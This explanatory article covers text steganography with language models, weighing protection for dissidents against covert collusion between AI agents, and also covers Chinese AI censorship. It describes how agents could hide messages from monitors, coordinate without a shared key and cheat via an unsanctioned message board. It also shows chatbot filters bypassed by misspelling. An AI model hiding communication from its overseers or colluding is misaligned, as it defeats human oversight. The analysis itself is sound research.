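# Hidden messages in text: protection for dissidents, risk of collusion between AI agents

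## Two uses of hidden messages and the warden who reads them

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, so that an observer does not know the hidden message exists. The word comes from the Greek for "covered writing". Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BCE, describes how a warning about the Persian king Xerxes reached the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. For most of its history, steganography was slow manual work that needed some luck. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it much easier because they can produce any amount of ordinary-looking prose with a message hidden inside it.

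In March 2023, Christian Schroeder de Witt, a computer scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues announced an algorithm that hides data in the output of AI models without leaving a statistical trace. According to the University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, it might help dissidents, investigative journalists and aid workers, some of them in countries where encryption is illegal. Less than a year later, Schroeder de Witt co-authored *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), which warned that AI systems working together could use the same technique to coordinate without their supervisors seeing. The two views are compatible, but a detector built to catch the AI systems might also catch the dissidents.

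### Hiding the content and hiding the message

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but it doesn't hide that the message exists. Suppose a woman in a country that watches its dissidents wants to tell a reporter to meet her at the station on Friday. If she encrypts the note, the police can see that she sent gibberish to a reporter, and that may be enough for them to act. If she uses steganography to hide the note in ordinary text, they see a paragraph about her sister's dumplings, and the reporter uses a key to recover the time and place from it. In practice, a careful sender encrypts the note first and then hides the encrypted text.

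The difference also matters outside dictatorships. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) mentions a British police force that worried about criminals listening to its radios. Encryption did not solve the problem, because the criminals reacted whenever they noticed encrypted signals nearby. Steganography therefore has to meet a stricter standard than encryption, since it fails once an adversary detects a hidden message, even if the adversary cannot read it. Christian Cachin, a cryptographer at the University of Bern, told Quanta Magazine (*Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, 2023) that at that point the sender "has lost the game".

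### The prisoners' problem

Most writing on the subject starts from a story that Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told in 1983. He called it the prisoners' problem, which is unrelated to the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Two accomplices, named Alice and Bob in later versions, are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through the warden, who reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds anything in cipher. They therefore have to hide the plan in a letter that looks harmless.

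In Simmons's version, the warden carries the prisoners' letters because he hopes to forge one and fool a prisoner with it. The prisoners expect this, so they insist that each letter carry a code proving who wrote it. Retellings tend to omit the code, although that is where Simmons hid the plan. The words of his letters mean exactly what they appear to mean. Later writers moved the secret into the wording.

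Anderson and Petitcolas call the prison story "a ruse" to interest academics in a problem that was then classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, dates the case to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Klaus Schmeh explains the set-up in ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). Trucks would drive constantly between the silos, some with a missile and some with a dummy load, so that a surprise attack could not single out the silos holding the 100 real missiles. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with a sensor and a cryptographic module that the Soviets had built. When the Soviets queried it, the unit would report "missile" or "no missile", along with a checksum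 to prove the report genuine. More than 100 reports of "missile" would show that the Americans had cheated.

Simmons saw that the checksum could carry a hidden message as well as proof. The Soviets had designed the module that computed it, and ten spare bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. The Americans would inspect each reply, find a valid answer to the agreed question, and unknowingly pass on the location of their own missile. According to Schmeh, the National Security Agency thought the trick was sound in theory but easy to prevent in practice, and the scheme was eventually dropped because of its cost. One of Schmeh's readers doubts parts of this history, arguing that the SALT II treaty did not limit Minuteman missiles in the way Simmons remembered. Simmons may have had a different missile in mind. The cryptography does not depend on this history, since he published constructions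 that anyone can check.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the simplest of these, which smuggles out a single bit. The warden holds a key that decrypts every message, and he uses it to confirm that each message has the expected content. He does not know that the sender has two encryption keys, which turn the same message into different ciphertexts that both decrypt correctly. The sender uses the first key to signal 0 and the second to signal 1. The receiver, who has both keys, re-encrypts the decrypted message with each and sees which result matches the ciphertext he received.

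Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, leave far more room. In a scheme by Taher Elgamal the signer has a secret number *u* and draws a fresh random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*. The first is *x* = *w*^*r*, computed modulo a large prime *p*, where *w* is a fixed public number. The second is whatever value of *y* solves

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

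Simmons replaced *r* with the hidden message. The signature still passes every public test. A receiver who also knows *u* can solve the equation for *r* and read the message, but the warden, who doesn't know *u*, sees only an ordinary signature. The hidden channel now carries as much information as the open one. The same substitution is possible in principle wherever a system makes a random choice that the sender controls, and a language model normally makes such a choice at every word.

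*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 Sandia paper, describes the solution found in arms control, a system in which each party contributes its own authentication channel, trusts only that channel, and keeps no data secret from the others. But all the parties must agree on the equipment, which a censor and a dissident will not do.

### Letters, keys and wardens

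Cover text is ordinary text with nothing hidden in it, or the kind of text a hidden message must resemble. Stegotext is text that carries a hidden message. The shared key is secret data that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand and that Bob needs to recover the message. Anderson and Petitcolas adopt a rule from cryptography, which is to assume that the warden knows the method and lacks only the key. This is sensible because the police will sooner or later learn of any method that thousands of people use.

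In 1998, Cachin set the strictest standard for hiding messages. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates it, a scheme is perfectly secure if its stegotext has exactly the same probability distribution as the cover text. A warden without the key then learns nothing from the statistics of the text, however much computing power he has.

A passive warden only reads the messages and raises the alarm if he finds something, while an active warden also alters them. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", in case the exact words were a signal. The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" An active warden can also add text of his own. In 1586 the English secret police, who had broken the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots, added a forged postscript to one of her letters asking for the names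 of the six men who were to kill Queen Elizabeth, and got them.

An active warden has a large advantage because he can destroy hidden messages without detecting them, by rewording every letter. But he has to limit his changes because they also damage honest letters. Anderson and Petitcolas suggest that a warden who distorts a prisoner's mail too heavily, with no hard evidence against him, might be violating the prisoner's rights.

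### Dissidents and AI agents in the cells

To put AI systems in the prisoners' place, we need to know roughly how they write. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws the next token from that distribution, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) calls the "LLM distribution". In an invented example, the words "The train was" might be followed by "late" with a probability of 40 per cent, "full" with 15 per cent and "cancelled" with 10 per cent, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

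That draw has the same role as Simmons's *r*. It also makes machine-written text well suited to hiding messages. Cachin told Quanta Magazine that his standard is not feasible for text that people write, because a sender would need a perfect simulation of how a person chooses words. For text that a model writes, the sender can compute the probabilities of the model's word choices.

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, use other software and send messages to other agents. It works through long tasks with little human help.

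In the first use, Alice is a dissident, Bob is her contact abroad, and the warden is the state, or a platform that reads messages on the state's behalf. AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, according to The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (December 2025). The state also controls the network, the courts and the police, but it does not know the key and cannot read Alice's thoughts. It can search her phone, however, and Schroeder de Witt himself warned in the University of Oxford announcement that finding a steganography app there would defeat even the best algorithm.

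Mistakes harm the state much less than they harm writers. If the state misses a hidden message, one message gets through. If it finds one, the sender may go to prison. If it raises a false alarm, someone who hid nothing gets into trouble. A government that punishes people for what they write has little reason to worry about that.

When the prisoners are AI agents, the warden is the company or person who runs them, often helped by another AI system that reads their messages. In the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Schroeder de Witt calls this the "GenAI prisoner problem", in which several agents have to solve a task together while an overseer follows their conversation. This overseer can have powers that no prison warden ever had. Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors that only read messages from monitors that also see each agent's internal state and can rerun the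 agent to see what it would do. The closest a state can come to this with a person is searching their phone. Either type of monitor can be passive or active, and an active monitor with full access can rewrite the agent's internal state as well as its messages.

Alice and Bob had to agree on a key before their arrest. But Motwani and colleagues point out that AI agents may be able to settle on a code without discussing it, if what they have in common makes one choice obvious to all of them. This may be especially likely for copies of a single model, which have a great deal in common.

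Motwani and colleagues offer a reason why agents might collude in secret. They split an agent's objective into a main goal, such as raising the value of a portfolio, and some conditions, such as not committing fraud. They then assume that collusion helps with the main goal, and that an agent is penalised for breaking the conditions only if the monitor catches it. Under these assumptions, secret collusion scores higher than honest work, while open collusion scores lower if the penalty outweighs the gain. Training that rewards the score will then push agents towards secrecy, even if they don't intend to deceive. The weak point is the assumption that collusion helps, which will hold for some tasks but not others. The assumption that penalties depend on detection seems to me hard to dispute, because supervision commonly works that way.

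Agents can also get around their overseers without steganography. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents helped each other cheat through an unsanctioned message board. Such a board is a covert channel, meaning any route for information that the party in charge did not intend or does not see, even if nobody disguises the text.

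If an operator misses a hidden channel, agents may leak private data, rig prices, or evade their safety rules together. A false alarm stops a harmless job, which wastes money and annoys an engineer, but nobody goes to prison. Considering only the harm from these mistakes, it is reasonable to watch agents far more closely than anyone should watch people.

The two cases are hard to separate because language models would write both the dissident's paragraph about dumplings and the agents' status reports, and a detector that works from the text alone takes no account of who is writing to whom. Whether to build such a detector depends on how much a hidden channel gives a censored person beyond what encryption and existing tools for getting past state blocking provide, and on how much harm agents could do with the same kind of channel. It also depends on whether companies and governments that learn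 to find hidden messages between machines, or someone who buys the equipment from them, would start looking for hidden messages between people.

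## How a message is hidden in machine-written text

A sender can hide a message in a language model's output by using the message's bits, instead of random numbers, to select each token. The sender encrypts the message first so that its bits look random and the resulting text resembles the model's ordinary output. The receiver runs the same model from the same prompt, works out which bits led to each token, and decrypts them with the shared key.

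Older methods hid a message by altering an existing text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes that add spaces, switch between British and American spellings, or replace words with synonyms. Statistical tests can find these changes, and the schemes carry little information because an ordinary sentence has few places where a change would go unnoticed. A language model that writes the whole text can hide information at almost every word.

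### Bits that choose words

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the four bits 0110. They share a secret key, 1101, which they will use only once. Alice writes 0 wherever the message and the key agree and 1 wherever they differ, and gets 1011. If she and Bob picked the key at random, every result was equally likely, whatever the message. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. It needs a key as long as the message, so practical systems usually stretch a short key into a long run of bits that look random.

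Alice then gives a language model the prompt "The train was". In this invented example the model offers only three next words, and she assigns each of them a code:

| Next word | Model's probability | Bits that select it | Chance that random bits select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| full | 1/4 | 10 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| cancelled | 1/4 | 11 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

Her encrypted bits start with 10, so the next word is "full". Suppose that after "The train was full" the model assigns probability 1/2 to "again" and 1/4 each to "of" and "and", and that she uses the same three codes. The remaining bits, 11, select "and". She can now let the model finish the sentence normally.

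Bob gives the same prompt to his own copy of the model and sees the same lists. "Full" means 10 and "and" means 11, so he has 1011, which he combines with the key to get 0110. The warden can run the model too, and if he knows the codes, he can extract 1011. But ordinary text from the model would also yield random-looking bits, so he can't tell from them whether the text hides a message.

The last two columns of the table show why the hiding leaves no trace. Random bits select each word exactly as often as the model would have. The message must therefore be encrypted, so that its bits look random. In the standard computer code for English text, for example, every letter begins with a 0, so an unencrypted message would skew the choice of words.

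In this example, a word carries one bit half of the time and two bits the other half, for an average of 1.5. This average is the entropy of the list, which measures how unpredictable the next word is. A word of probability *p* counts for log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the entropy is the average over all the words, weighted by probability. A scheme that leaves the probabilities unchanged cannot hide more bits per word than this on average.

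### Uneven probabilities

A real model's probabilities are rarely such convenient fractions. Early schemes used Huffman codes, a tool from data compression that gives short codes to likely words, and accepted the resulting mismatch with the model's probabilities. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of the word "coli" in a context where the model assigns it a probability close to 1. Its code must be at least one bit long, so random bits select it at most half of the time. The rest of the time, the text contains a word that the model would almost never have written.

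A smaller mismatch shows how to repair this. Suppose the model offers word A with probability 0.6 and word B with probability 0.4, and Alice has one random bit to send. If 0 meant A and 1 meant B, each word would appear half of the time, and A would be too rare. Instead, she always writes A when the bit is 0. When the bit is 1, she draws a random number of her own and writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The combined probabilities are:

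| | Word A | Word B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The bottom row matches the model exactly, but this means Bob cannot always read the bit. If he sees B, the bit was certainly 1, but if he sees A, it was 0 with probability 5/6. On average, the word removes about 0.61 bits of his initial one bit of uncertainty.

Alice can resolve Bob's remaining doubt with later words, since she knows what he has seen and can calculate what he now believes. Suppose the first word was A, and the next is again a choice between A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If her bit is 0, she now writes A with probability 0.72 and B with probability 0.28. If it is 1, she always writes B. Because 0 is now five times as likely as 1, A still appears 60 per cent of the time (5/6 × 0.72 = 0.6). If Bob sees a second A, he knows the bit is 0,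 but if he sees B, he is still unsure and Alice continues with the next word.

### What "perfectly secure" means

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of what he reads. The text came either from the distribution of cover text, *C*, or from the distribution of stegotext, *S*. Cachin measures the gap between them with a quantity known as relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence:

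*D*(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every possible text *x*, and *C*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) are the probabilities of that text under the two explanations. The fraction measures how strongly a given text favours innocence. The divergence is the average strength of that evidence in honest text, in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

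The crude scheme in which 0 meant A and 1 meant B has a divergence of 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029 bits per word. Each word gives little evidence, but the evidence adds up. A thousand such words of honest text give 29 bits, or odds of about 500 million to one in favour of innocence, and a thousand words of stegotext would give about equally strong evidence of a hidden message.

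The divergence measures how detectable a message is, not whether the warden can read it. Cachin gives the example of a cover text of random bits that always has an even number of 1s. A sender encrypts a single bit perfectly, puts it in the first position and sets the last bit to make the number of 1s odd. The warden learns nothing about the message's content, but he can tell from the odd count that there is a message, and the divergence is infinite.

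For years, the known ways of reaching zero applied only to special kinds of cover text, such as uniformly random bits. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives a general description of every scheme that reaches zero. It proves that a way of embedding encrypted bits is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling generates it. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities with fixed row and column totals. The table for words A and B above is a coupling whose rows add up to the probabilities of the bits and whose columns add up to the probabilities of the words.

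For a perfectly secure scheme, consider a table of how often each string of bits occurs together with each text, with a row for each string and a column for each text. The rows have the right totals because the encrypted bits are uniformly random, and the columns do because perfect security means that the texts keep their normal frequencies, so the table is a coupling. Conversely, any coupling can be used as a scheme. The sender finds the row for the bits to be sent and picks a text with probability proportional to its entry in that row. The texts then have the right frequencies because the columns have the right totals.

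A pair of distributions can have many couplings, and some are useless. Alice could ignore her bit and always write A with probability 0.6, which is perfectly secure and tells Bob nothing. A second theorem identifies the best ones. The information that the text gives about the bits is

*I* = *H*(bits) + *H*(text) − *H*(bits and text together),

where *H* is the entropy. The encryption fixes the first term and perfect security fixes the second, so a scheme carries the most information when the joint entropy is as small as possible. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this a minimum-entropy coupling. The table above is one, and its figures are 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 = 0.61.

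The security is perfect only when Alice and Bob use a one-time pad. If they stretch a short key instead, the bits look random to anyone without enormous computing power, so no feasible program can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling stegotext from cover text. In practice, the difference hardly matters, because a warden is limited to real computers.

### From the theorem to working methods

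Finding an exact minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large tables. Fast approximations exist, and according to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, the best is guaranteed to come within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. But even these approximations cannot handle a table with a row for every possible message and a column for every possible paragraph.

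Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore used a method called iMEC, which works one token at a time. It cuts the encrypted message into blocks of 10 to 20 bits and tracks what Bob would believe about each one. At every token, it picks the block Bob is least certain about, couples those beliefs with the model's list of next tokens, draws a token and updates the beliefs, as in the second step with words A and B. Bob repeats the same updates from the text alone. The embedding stops when every block has less than 0.1 bits of uncertainty left. With this threshold, fewer than one bit in a million was wrong. Larger blocks waste less of the model's randomness but take longer. With 20-bit blocks, the coupling took about ten times as long as running GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

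Meteor, which Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, comes from a different line of work and adapts arithmetic coding, another compression method. It encrypts the bits afresh at each step, according to *Shifting-Merging* (2025). Yan and Murawaki explain that it must round the model's probabilities to binary fractions, and that it cannot carry unused randomness from one token to the next because it treats each token separately. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured a clear divergence, as did Yan and Murawaki, so *Shifting-Merging* seems wrong, by Cachin's definition, to call Meteor perfectly secure. Kaptchuk and colleagues aimed for the computational guarantee, but the divergence Yan and Murawaki report is larger than that of the crude A-and-B scheme. A warden with a copy of the model should be able to notice it, at least in the version they tested.

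Discop, published by Jinyang Ding and colleagues in 2023, uses the shared key at every token as well as in the encryption. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes the mechanism. The words are laid along a line from 0 to 1, with A covering 0 to 0.6 and B the rest. The key gives Alice and Bob the same random number *r*. Alice writes the word at *r* to send a 0, or the word at *r* + 1/2 to send a 1, wrapping round past 1. If *r* is 0.3, the positions 0.3 and 0.8 select A and B, so Bob can read the bit. If *r* is 0.05, both positions fall on A, so she cannot send a bit with that word. Because *r* is random, the words keep their frequencies whichever bit she sends.

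In this example the two positions fall on different words 80 per cent of the time, so each word carries 0.8 bits on average. This is more than the 0.61 bits of the minimum-entropy coupling, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that Alice's extra random numbers are private and here Bob knows them too. Discop can send several bits at once by using more positions, but when one word is much more likely than the rest, many of the positions fall on it and the capacity drops. A slower version sorts the words into a tree and recovers most of the lost capacity.

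Yan and Murawaki's 2026 method treats the whole message as one number. In their example, a 16-bit message is the number 20,219, in a range from 0 to 65,536. The sender divides that range among the candidates for the next word in proportion to their probabilities. A word with probability 0.65 gets the part from 0 to 42,598.4, which contains 20,219, so the sender writes that word. That part becomes the new range, which the sender divides in the same way to choose the following word. The range shrinks with every word until its midpoint, rounded to a whole number, is the message.

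This plain version, known as range coding, slightly distorts the model's probabilities. A range of whole numbers cannot be split at exactly 42,598.4, so the word's true chance is 42,599 in 65,536, slightly over 0.65. In tests on GPT-2, the distortion averaged only about 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token. Yan and Murawaki also object that a single number determines all the draws, which could leave patterns for a detector to find. They therefore shift the number before each word by a random amount taken from the key, wrapping round at the end of the current range. The shifted number is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so each word appears with exactly the model's probability. To decode the message, Bob rebuilds the ranges from the text, takes the midpoint of the last range and undoes the shifts in reverse order.

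Yan and Murawaki compared the methods by hiding 128 random bits in each of 1,000 texts from GPT-2. They included SparSamp, a 2025 method that mixes the message into the random numbers and spaces those numbers out so that different messages rarely lead to the same word.

| Method | Average divergence (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used | Speed (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
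| Meteor | 0.042 | 4.17 | 72% | 950 |
| Meteor, sorted | 0.041 | 4.77 | 82% | 25 |
| iMEC | 0 | 4.16 | 71% | 27 |
| Discop | 0 | 2.31 | 39% | 218 |
| Discop, sorted | 0 | 5.58 | 95% | 44 |
| SparSamp | 0 | 5.74 | 97% | 1,268 |
| Range coding with shifts | 0 | 5.93 | 100% | 1,555 |

The zeros come from mathematical arguments, although Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested iMEC and found no divergence beyond rounding error. The capacity figures are less settled. In their tests, iMEC with 20-bit blocks carried more than either version of Meteor, whereas here the sorted version of Meteor carries clearly more than iMEC. The settings may explain part of this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues limited GPT-2 to its more likely tokens, while Yan and Murawaki used the whole vocabulary, which disadvantages a method that has to build a coupling for every token. Each team also found that its own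 method performed best.

The methods differ in reliability. iMEC gets a small share of bits wrong, though a stricter stopping rule can reduce it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that Meteor got stuck in what seemed an endless loop in about 3 per cent of runs, and they left those runs out of their results. Discop and SparSamp give up some capacity so that Bob never has to guess. Range coding recovers the message exactly, provided both sides calculate with enough decimal places and agree on the message's length beforehand.

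Capacity is no longer much of an obstacle for a short note. "Station Friday 6" is 16 characters long, or 128 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. With Llama-2, a larger model that Meta released in 2023, range coding hid 3.57 bits per token, so the note would need about 36 tokens, a sentence or two. At that rate, a secret of 1,024 characters would fill about 2,300 tokens, and hiding one took Yan and Murawaki just under three minutes. The larger models in their tests hid fewer bits per token because their next words were easier to predict. The entropy was about 5.9 bits per token for GPT-2 and 3.5 for Llama-2.

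In an August 2026 survey, Yan and colleagues, who include both inventors of the range-coding method, count 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 ways of detecting them. They list 95 papers on methods that use modern text generators, 36 of them from 2025 or later. They also compare six methods that aim at provable security, four of which keep the model's probabilities unchanged. They think the remaining problems are mostly engineering and unrealistic assumptions, and they say the field still lacks ready-to-use software.

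### What the proofs assume

The proofs compare stegotext with what the model would have written, not with what Alice would have written. Cachin saw this problem from the start. By his definition, hiding a message in a string of random bits is perfectly secure if the cover text is also random bits, but he remarks that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". The value of the guarantee depends on how closely the model imitates the letters that normally pass through the prison.

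Yan and colleagues accept that a stegotext can match a model's output and still be conspicuous to human readers, and most of the papers they surveyed did not test this on readers. In one sample that Yan and Murawaki print, a small model called OPT-1.3b continues a sentence about free time with "flat screen, planner style arrangement cards". The model's ordinary output, with nothing hidden in it, is almost as strange, so the stegotext passes the mathematical test. A policeman who found it in a letter to a reporter would still wonder about it. Newer models write far better, but even fluent prose can be suspicious if it doesn't sound like the sender or fit what she usually writes about.

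AI agents fit the assumption better than people do, because their overseers expect them to write like a language model. But these algorithms require the sender to control the random draws, and the operator's software normally makes those draws for an agent. To use such an algorithm, the agent would have to take over that software or run another model as a tool.

Alice and Bob also need the same model, the same prompt and the same key. Most methods require access to the model's full list of probabilities, which usually means running an openly available model on their own machines. A few newer schemes don't need these probabilities, and in some of them only the sender needs the model. If Alice and Bob always use the same prompt, all their letters start from the same topic, but if they change it, they must tell each other, and that exchange needs protecting too.

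Alice and Bob can get different probabilities even from identical models. Calculations on different hardware can produce slightly different results, and models that a company hosts online sometimes return different probabilities for the same prompt. A tiny difference can put Alice's number on one side of a boundary and Bob's on the other, after which Bob may decode nonsense.

Word splitting is another common cause of failure. Alice's model might write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", but the text she sends contains only letters. If Bob's software reads "unhappy" as a single token, he reconstructs different choices, and the rest of the message can be lost. Some remedies remove the ambiguous tokens from the list, which prevents errors but changes the probabilities. The SyncPool method groups the ambiguous tokens together and uses the shared key to choose within each group. This prevents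 all such errors without changing the probabilities, but the choices within a group carry none of the message. When SyncPool is applied to a model's entire vocabulary, it can't hide any message at all, according to Yan and colleagues.

The end of a text can give Alice away even if every word is perfect. In most experiments the software stops as soon as the message is complete, often in the middle of a sentence. Range coding leaves a subtler clue. Each token shrinks the range in proportion to its probability, and the embedding ends when the range is about one unit wide. A text that hides 128 bits therefore tends to stop when the product of its tokens' probabilities reaches roughly 1 in 2¹²⁸. A warden who had the model and the prompt could calculate that product himself. Yan and Murawaki leave the stopping point out of their proof, arguing that an observer cannot efficiently compute its probability,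 but this seems doubtful if he knows everything except the key. Alice can remove the clue by letting the model continue to a natural ending, as long as Bob can tell where the message stopped.

The proofs assume a passive warden, who reads the text but doesn't change it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues state that their text must reach Bob unchanged, a requirement they call unrealistic in some settings. If someone corrects a spelling or replaces one word, Bob's model has a different context from that point on and computes different probabilities. Some newer methods add error-correcting codes, which use part of the capacity for extra bits that let Bob repair a limited amount of damage. Others use positions in the text that are less affected by changes elsewhere.

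## How states read text with AI, and what hiding adds to encryption

In the prisoners' story, one warden reads every letter, but China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, too many for any staff of censors to keep up with. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that software now does the first check on the large platforms. How much a dissident gains from hiding a message depends partly on how well that software interprets text, and partly on what encrypting the message would have revealed.

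### From word lists to written instructions

The older method is a list of banned words. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues) traces its history. In 2006 and 2007, researchers studied how China's national firewall cut off web connections that contained a listed word, and in 2011 others found a word filter inside the Chinese edition of Skype. By 2016 WeChat, the country's main messaging app, was also matching combinations of words, so a message could be blocked for containing two words that were each allowed alone.

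Checking text against a list of banned words is fast and cheap, but it ignores what a sentence means. It may block a harmless remark that contains a listed word, and it will miss a complaint made only of ordinary words, such as "They took my cousin on Tuesday and the station says it has never heard of him."

Machine-learning classifiers came next. Engineers train a classifier on thousands of texts that people have sorted, and it estimates the probability that a new text belongs to a given category. The operator decides what to do at each level of probability. A language model can do the same job with much less preparation, because the operator can describe the category to it in ordinary sentences.

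In March 2025, a leak showed what such a description looks like. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, had found the data on an unsecured server in China. It held 133,000 pieces of content and prompts in 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, examined a small part of the material, which consisted of articles, mostly from 2024, each with the same prompt attached. The prompt told a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and to put the article into one of 38 categories, from culture and sport to politics. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. One article advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. A word list could easily have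 missed it, but it fits the written description of "social developments", which mentions social problems and emergencies.

Nobody has established who built the dataset. The server had links to Baidu, the search company, but China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source. The dataset is also not direct evidence of censorship. Its stated purpose in the prompt is "public opinion monitoring", an industry that grew up after a slave-labour scandal in 2007 and tells officials and companies what people are discussing online. The sorting covered public articles, both loyal and awkward. The leak shows that someone in China used, or planned to use, a language model to sort political writing by subject on a large scale, but whether anyone used the results to delete posts is unknown.

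The evidence on deletion comes from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It describes products that Baidu and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, sell to other companies. Those companies must by law police their own users. Tencent's system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour, and a version for workplaces checks nicknames, group chats and internal announcements. Baidu's software screens everything first and passes borderline items to people, who handle satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context. Much of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of what they offer than of how well the products work.

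Job advertisements are more independent evidence of whether the software still needs human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 advertisements for content reviewers from 2025. Employers asked for "political acumen" and an eye for emerging topics, and most often offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about 420 to 840 US dollars). They also expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes and any new slang, so that engineers could improve it. Companies would have little reason to keep hiring reviewers if the software could manage alone, though each correction slightly reduces the work left for them.

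State-aligned operators may also use foreign models. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that was misusing them.

### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

Most of this software works in Chinese. Ryan and colleagues explain that companies have little commercial reason to build good models for the languages of 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million ethnic Koreans, so the state pays for the work. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops language models in all four languages. The laboratory's website describes the goal of this research as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow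 topics, judge the sentiment of posts and warn officials early. Ryan and colleagues say some such systems are already in testing, and companies still advertise for reviewers who can read Tibetan and Uyghur.

Since 1 July 2026, China has also had a Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress. Article 31 mentions AI and includes a duty to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, written four months after the law took effect, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that it demands more policing than AI can yet deliver. The models they tested would still write hate speech when asked to in Kazakh or Mongolian. This test is rather indirect, because a chatbot that writes something forbidden might still recognise it in someone else's post, and the police need not rely on commercial chatbots. But the result is consistent with Ryan and colleagues' finding that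 commercial models are weak in these languages.

Poor Tibetan models make AI censorship less effective, but they also make it harder for Tibetan writers to hide messages. The methods in the previous section need a model that writes convincing prose, and a sender would have trouble finding one in Tibetan. If the state's investment produces good Tibetan models and someone publishes them, they will help both censors and senders.

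### Keyword filters in front of language models

The best test of censorship in practice suggests that it lags well behind the technology. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Ablove and colleagues examined five Chinese chatbot services. They wrote 80 questions on sensitive subjects with the help of three experts. They put each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran the whole set five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the services, which revealed blocks that were not explained on screen.

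| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | 6% |

All five services could block a question before the model answered it, or cut off the answer. They blocked questions very consistently. In four of the services, a question that was blocked once was blocked all five times. Of the 349 queries that had an answer blocked, only 29 had it blocked in every run, presumably because the model words its answer differently each time. Qwen wrote a complete reply to "Who is the leader of China?" and sent it to the browser, where a content warning replaced it.

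Ablove and colleagues tested what triggered the filters on questions by submitting the sensitive terms from each blocked question in every combination. Every blocked question contained at least one combination that triggered the filter on its own. When they misspelled the terms in English, or replaced them in Chinese with characters that sound the same, every question got through. They got past the filters on answers by asking the model to use substitute words or to misspell its reply.

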